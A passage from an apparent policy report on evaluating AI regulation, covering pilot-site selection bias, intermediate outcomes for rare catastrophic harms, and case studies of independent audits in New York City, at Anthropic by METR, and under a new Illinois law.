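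A government can mislead itself if it runs five small AI pilots and publicises only the one that worked. Officials can easily prevent this by announcing every pilot before it starts and publishing every result. DellaVigna and Linos could calculate a realistic average effect only because they had all of the nudge units' trials, including the disappointing ones.

Publishing every result doesn't help if the trial sites are unusual. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, analysed 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme run by the company Opower, covering 8.6 million American households. Each trial gave a sound estimate for its own site, but when he used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101, the predictions were substantially too high. Small samples don't explain the error, since the first ten sites had 512,000 households,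 according to the World Bank.

Allcott traced the error to the order in which electricity companies joined. Those in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more. Companies also began with the households that used the most energy and had the most to save, so the effect dropped as they extended the programme to others. An AI rule could also become less effective as it spread if the first companies to try it were the keen volunteers that fill regulatory sandboxes.

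Governments also choose favourable places for their own trials. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined policy trials in China since 1980 in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021). In more than 80 percent of them, the trial sites were more economically developed than other places, whereas random selection would have produced this about half the time. Local politicians who hoped for promotion also put extra resources into making the trials succeed, and the rest of the country did not get those resources when the policy became national. They found that the central government did not fully allow for either problem when it drew lessons from the trials.

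The extra effort is harder to correct for than the choice of place, because statisticians can adjust for a region's income but rarely have a record of how many extra hours its officials worked. A state attorney general who has championed the consent check may assign ten investigators to the pilot, and a reader of the results would see only that fraud fell.

Officials can avoid the problem by choosing pilot sites at random from all the places the rule will eventually cover. If they can run a pilot in only one place, they may learn more from a difficult one. The figures below are invented, and are for a reader who initially gives the rule a 40 percent chance of working.

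| Where the pilot runs | Succeeds if the rule works | Succeeds if it does not | Reader's estimate after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable place | 90% | 50% | 55% | 12% |
| A difficult place | 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |

A pilot that succeeds at a difficult site is much stronger evidence for a rule than one that succeeds at a favourable site, where extra money and committed staff could explain the result. Supporters have an incentive to choose a favourable site, because a pilot there is more likely to succeed whether or not the rule works. Opponents can insist on a hopeless site and then treat the failure as conclusive. Before the trial, the two sides could agree on a site that both consider typical.

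### Harms too rare to count

Some AI rules are meant to prevent events that may happen once in decades or never, such as a terrorist using an AI system to build a biological weapon. Even a well-designed pilot can't measure such a rule's effect by counting those events.

Suppose such a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a rule would halve that chance. In a five-year pilot, the chance of no catastrophe is 97.5 percent if the rule works and 95.1 percent if it does nothing. Five years without a catastrophe therefore give a likelihood ratio of 1.03 in favour of the rule working, which is about as informative as an endorsement in the GovAI survey. Distinguishing the two rates by counting catastrophes would take thousands of years.

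Organisers can instead measure intermediate outcomes, which are events earlier in the causal chain that happen often enough to count. Suppose a proposed rule would require AI companies to watch for customers seeking help with weapons and report them to a regulator within three days. A pilot could measure three things.

Compliance is the easiest outcome to measure, because officials only have to count the companies that monitor all customer requests. But a company can install monitoring software that catches almost nothing and still count as compliant. A high compliance rate would therefore show only that companies are willing to install software, though a low one would be a good reason to doubt the rule.

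The share of planted faults that a company detects is a measure closer to the harm. With the companies' permission, testers pose as customers and make requests that the software should catch. Ordinary records contain only the cases that somebody noticed, but testers who plant 20 requests and see the company catch 18 know that it missed two. With only 20 requests, though, the company's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

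Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. In the labelling study, platforms labelled 61 percent of the uploads the researchers had planted, which all had the standard hidden markings, but only 33 percent of the real deepfakes. Some real deepfakes may have lacked the markings, because people can remove them or use tools that don't add them.

An error of this kind can greatly exaggerate a rule's benefit. Suppose companies catch 40 percent of planted requests before the pilot and 70 percent during it, so the share they miss halves, from 60 to 30 percent. If real terrorists disguise their requests, and companies catch them only half as often as they catch testers, the share they miss falls only from 80 to 65 percent. That reduces the danger by about 19 percent rather than half. Even that figure assumes that the regulator acts on every report and that a terrorist who fails with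 one company doesn't succeed with another.

The third measure is time to report. Officials can tell each company to expect a test within the next six months, then time how long a report of a planted request takes to reach the regulator. A company that needs two weeks when it expects a test will probably not manage three days when it doesn't. A fast result could be misleading if companies save time by forwarding every alert without reading it, so officials should also count how many of the reports are usable.

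An intermediate outcome can improve while the harm gets worse. Höltervennhoff's team found that people became less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated images, but slightly worse at telling true from false overall. The team noticed the second effect only because they had included true claims and human-made images. The monitoring rule could fail in a similar way if dangerous customers moved to free models that they can run on their own computers, where no company would see their requests. The companies' detection rates would still look good, so the organisers would also need to look for these customers elsewhere.

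If testers plant the same kind of request each time, companies will tune their software to catch that kind. Testers can make this harder by keeping the requests secret, changing them often, and hiring people with relevant expertise to disguise them as a real attacker would. If the officials running the pilot want the rule to pass, someone else should write the requests, because the officials could make the rule look effective by writing easy ones.

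## One proposal under every method: independent audits

Supporters of AI regulation often propose that outside auditors examine AI systems or the companies that develop them. Researchers and officials have applied nearly all of these methods to some version of the idea, and a few auditors are already at work. But "audit" can mean different things, such as spending weeks trying to make a model misbehave or comparing a company's records with a list of legal duties.

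| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement survey, Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Should labs commission outside audits before deploying powerful models? | 98% agreed |
| Effectiveness survey, Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Would such audits reduce each of four risks, if the law required them and companies carried them out well? | 62 to 87% agreed |
| Delphi panel, Romanosky and colleagues, 2025 | How desirable and feasible are mandatory audits? | Among the least promising of 11 categories |
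| Impact assessment, EU, 2021 | What does an outside check of a high-risk system cost? | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| Tabletop exercise, Europe | How would a cabinet respond when criminals misuse an AI model? | Officials had only the developer's account of the model |
| Regulatory sandbox, Spain, 2025–26 | Can companies follow the AI Act with expert help? | 11 of 12 systems finished, but the organisers did the checking, not outside auditors |
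| Pilot, Singapore, 2025 | Can outside firms test AI applications that companies already use? | 16 firms did, and most wrote their own test questions |

The tabletop exercises give the best reason to want auditors, because the officials taking part could not check what a developer told them. The impact assessment gives a price for one kind of check, but doesn't estimate how many faults that check would find.

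### Why two groups of experts disagreed

GovAI's respondents endorsed audits almost unanimously, while RAND's panellists considered mandatory audits among the least promising measures. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Even if only 90 percent of such experts supported audits, a panel of 24 drawn from them would usually include two or three opponents, too few to put audits near the bottom of a list.

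GovAI's respondents rated a statement about what labs should do, while RAND's panellists rated a legal duty. Someone could agree with GovAI's statement and still believe that a legal duty would turn audits into form-filling. RAND's panellists also preferred voluntary safety standards to mandatory ones, so they might have rated voluntary audits higher.

But experts don't turn against audits just because they are compulsory. Uuk and colleagues asked about legally required audits, and most respondents thought these would reduce each of the four risks. However, they also assumed in their question that companies and regulators would be competent. RAND's panellists were judging feasibility, so they had to consider whether that was likely.

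"Feasible" can mean technically or politically feasible. In Uuk's survey, 98 percent of experts thought audits before release were technically feasible, meaning that auditors would know how to do them. RAND's panellists may have been thinking of politics instead. If they marked audits down mainly because they expected nothing from Congress, the result is partly out of date, because Illinois adopted an audit requirement less than four months after RAND published its report. If they expected companies to get round the audits, the Illinois law doesn't address that concern. RAND's published summary combines desirability and feasibility in the phrase "least promising", so it doesn't show which of the two counted against audits.

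The participants also differed. About half of GovAI's respondents worked at AI labs, while RAND's panel consisted of American experts in AI technology and policy. Schuett and colleagues took GovAI's statement about audits from plans that a lab had already announced, which may have raised support.

The timing of the two studies probably affected judgments about politics more than judgments about whether audits find faults. GovAI ran its survey in spring 2023, when the White House had just expressed concern about AI's dangers. RAND's panel met in early 2025, as a new administration was dismantling its predecessor's AI policy.

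GovAI's agree/disagree format raised support for audits, but not by enough to explain the gap. Subtracting the 14 points that such questions typically add would still leave 84 percent in favour. Having to choose between measures doesn't explain the gap either, since almost two-thirds of Uuk's respondents put audits among their ten preferred measures. However, they mostly compared audits with other things a company could do to its models or procedures, while RAND's panel compared them with other legal and policy tools.

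Most of the disagreement probably comes from doubt about how well companies and regulators would carry out a compulsory audit, because Uuk's survey removed that doubt and audits did well. Researchers could test this with a small survey that asks a random half of a group of experts whether labs should commission audits, and the other half whether the law should require them to. Everyone would then estimate how many companies would comply, and how much risk would fall if they did. With 25 experts in each half, chance could produce a gap of about 22 points, but a drop from near-unanimity to scepticism would be larger.

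### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. It enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The law applies to employers that use software to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion. Every year an independent auditor must calculate the software's "impact ratios" for sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is the share of one group that the software selects, divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In employment discrimination cases, 0.8 is a common rule of thumb for the lowest acceptable ratio.

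The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. If it doesn't, it can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't require employers to stop using software with a poor ratio, so it depends on publicity to change what they do.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, in the first months, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

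The investigators couldn't tell how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so the 95 percent that published no audit did not necessarily break it. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule a person. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of software meets that test. If the law covered all 391, 5 percent complied by publishing an audit. If it covered only 50, 36 percent complied, and if it covered only the 18 that published audits, all of them complied. A missing audit is therefore not evidence of a violation, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

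Nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a worse result could have decided that the law didn't cover its software and published nothing. It could also have stopped using the software, which is what the law's supporters would want. Either choice would have left the same evidence, so the high ratios don't show whether the law was working or employers were avoiding it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality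 of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6 percent of them. A company with one violation would then pass the city's check 94 percent of the time, and a company with none would always pass. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a company complies, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Researchers already knew that these companies had published audits, so the companies were probably among the more conscientious.

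The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. But when the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer who had allegedly broken the law.

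The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than investigate complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations. An agency that investigates only complaints can't know whether non-compliance is widespread.

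New York's experience supports the RAND panel's scepticism about compulsory audits. It is weaker evidence against audits in general, because a law with a clearer scope and a more active regulator might have done better. Neither team measured whether hiring became fairer. The city could have collected a baseline in the 18 months or more between enacting the law and enforcing it. For example, researchers could have sent employers in New York and a similar city fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent sex or race, then repeated the exercise after enforcement began.

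### An invited auditor at Anthropic

A company that invites auditors can show them far more than New York's employers had to publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on the computing power used in training, and internal forecasts, and they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They did not test the unreleased models.

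METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

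The assessment revealed information that readers of Anthropic's own publications could not have had. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

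This is the best evidence so far that an outside auditor can compare a developer's public account with its internal one, which the European officials could not do. But the public can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public and removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

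Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, because an audit meant to reduce the dangers of fast progress should not help competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

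Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. These conditions prevent a company from quietly deleting an unwelcome finding, but they don't help a reader who suspects that METR misread the evidence. Another option is to show the full version to someone in authority. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, suggests that Congress should ask for it.

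An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR's record suggests that this dependence has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. The finding that progress had doubled is weaker evidence of independence, because investors may welcome fast progress even if it worries safety researchers, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) noted that Anthropic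 was about to sell shares to the public.

The main weakness of an invited audit is that the host can change its terms. Midway through METR's audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion. A law could prevent this by specifying what auditors must see. This is an argument for compulsory audits, and the RAND panel's preference for voluntary measures doesn't refute it. Anthropic also volunteered, so its openness shows little about how a reluctant company would behave.

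METR's audit took roughly 1,100 hours, equal to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Even at the €32 an hour in the EU's cost study, which experts thought too low, that comes to about €35,000, almost five times the EU's highest estimate for an outside check of one high-risk system. The two jobs are very different, but a legislator who reads the EU's estimate and pictures an audit like METR's will expect far too much for the money.

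### What Illinois should measure before 2028

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first American state law to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits become compulsory a year later. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must then be audited annually. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

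Skadden and Latham & Watkins describe an audit of the developer's compliance, which is narrower than the "third-party audits of AI models" in the title of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the Act's duties, which include publishing safety practices, reporting significant safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A developer with poor safety practices could follow them exactly, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. GovAI's respondents endorsed something closer to a safety test of the model itself.

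The Act avoids one of New York's problems, because a regulator can verify a company's revenue much more easily than the role of software in a hiring decision. But nobody can learn whether the audits work by comparing Illinois with other states, even California and New York, which have similar laws without audits. The same few companies sell to customers in all three states, so if an audit for Illinois made a model safer, it would be safer for everyone.

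The best comparison is with 2027, when the same companies will have most of the Act's duties but no compulsory audit. Officials or independent researchers would have to collect the baseline data during that year.

| What to measure in 2027 | How to measure it | What to look for after 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers the audit duty will cover | The attorney general publishes a list | Whether every company on it commissions an audit |
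| Whether developers keep their published safety promises | Reviewers pick promises at random and ask for proof | Whether developers keep more of them |
| Whether developers report incidents | Researchers compare official reports with incidents that journalists and outside testers uncover | Whether developers report a larger share, and sooner |
| What auditors may see in voluntary audits | Auditors record each refused request and each important redaction | Whether compulsion gets them more |
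| How many breaches auditors find | Two teams examine the same developer separately | Whether a clean audit means much |

Companies that expect an auditor in 2028 may fix problems in 2027, so the baseline for safety promises and incidents may be better than it would be without the Act. Comparing the two years would then understate the benefit. The comparison could also overstate it, since other laws, rivals' accidents and pressure from customers may improve safety in the same period. With only a handful of developers, statistics can't separate these influences. Reviewers could ask each company to document why it made a change, and give more weight to changes that followed a specific finding by an auditor.

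Using two audit teams also makes it possible to estimate how many breaches both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 breaches and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it seems to catch about half of all breaches. Its 10 would then imply a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so both missed about 4. The calculation assumes that the teams work separately and that all breaches are equally easy to find. If a developer has hidden some well, the true total is higher.

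If a team catches half of all breaches, a company with one breach would get a clean report half the time. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of compliance, which is much better than the 1.06 for New York's officials but still leaves considerable doubt.

Under the Act, developers hire their own auditors, so an auditor who finds too many breaches may lose a customer. To measure this sponsor effect, the state could choose the second team by lot from a list of qualified firms and pay it from public funds. If the developer's auditor regularly found fewer breaches than the state's team, legislators would have a good reason to stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

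The annual timetable also needs a test. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, almost four months later. If AI continues to improve at twice its earlier pace, a year between audits will bring as much change as two years used to. Researchers could count the major models each developer deploys in 2027, including internally, and how many of them an annual audit would reach only after months of use. If most would be audited that late, Illinois could require an audit before each major release instead of every year.
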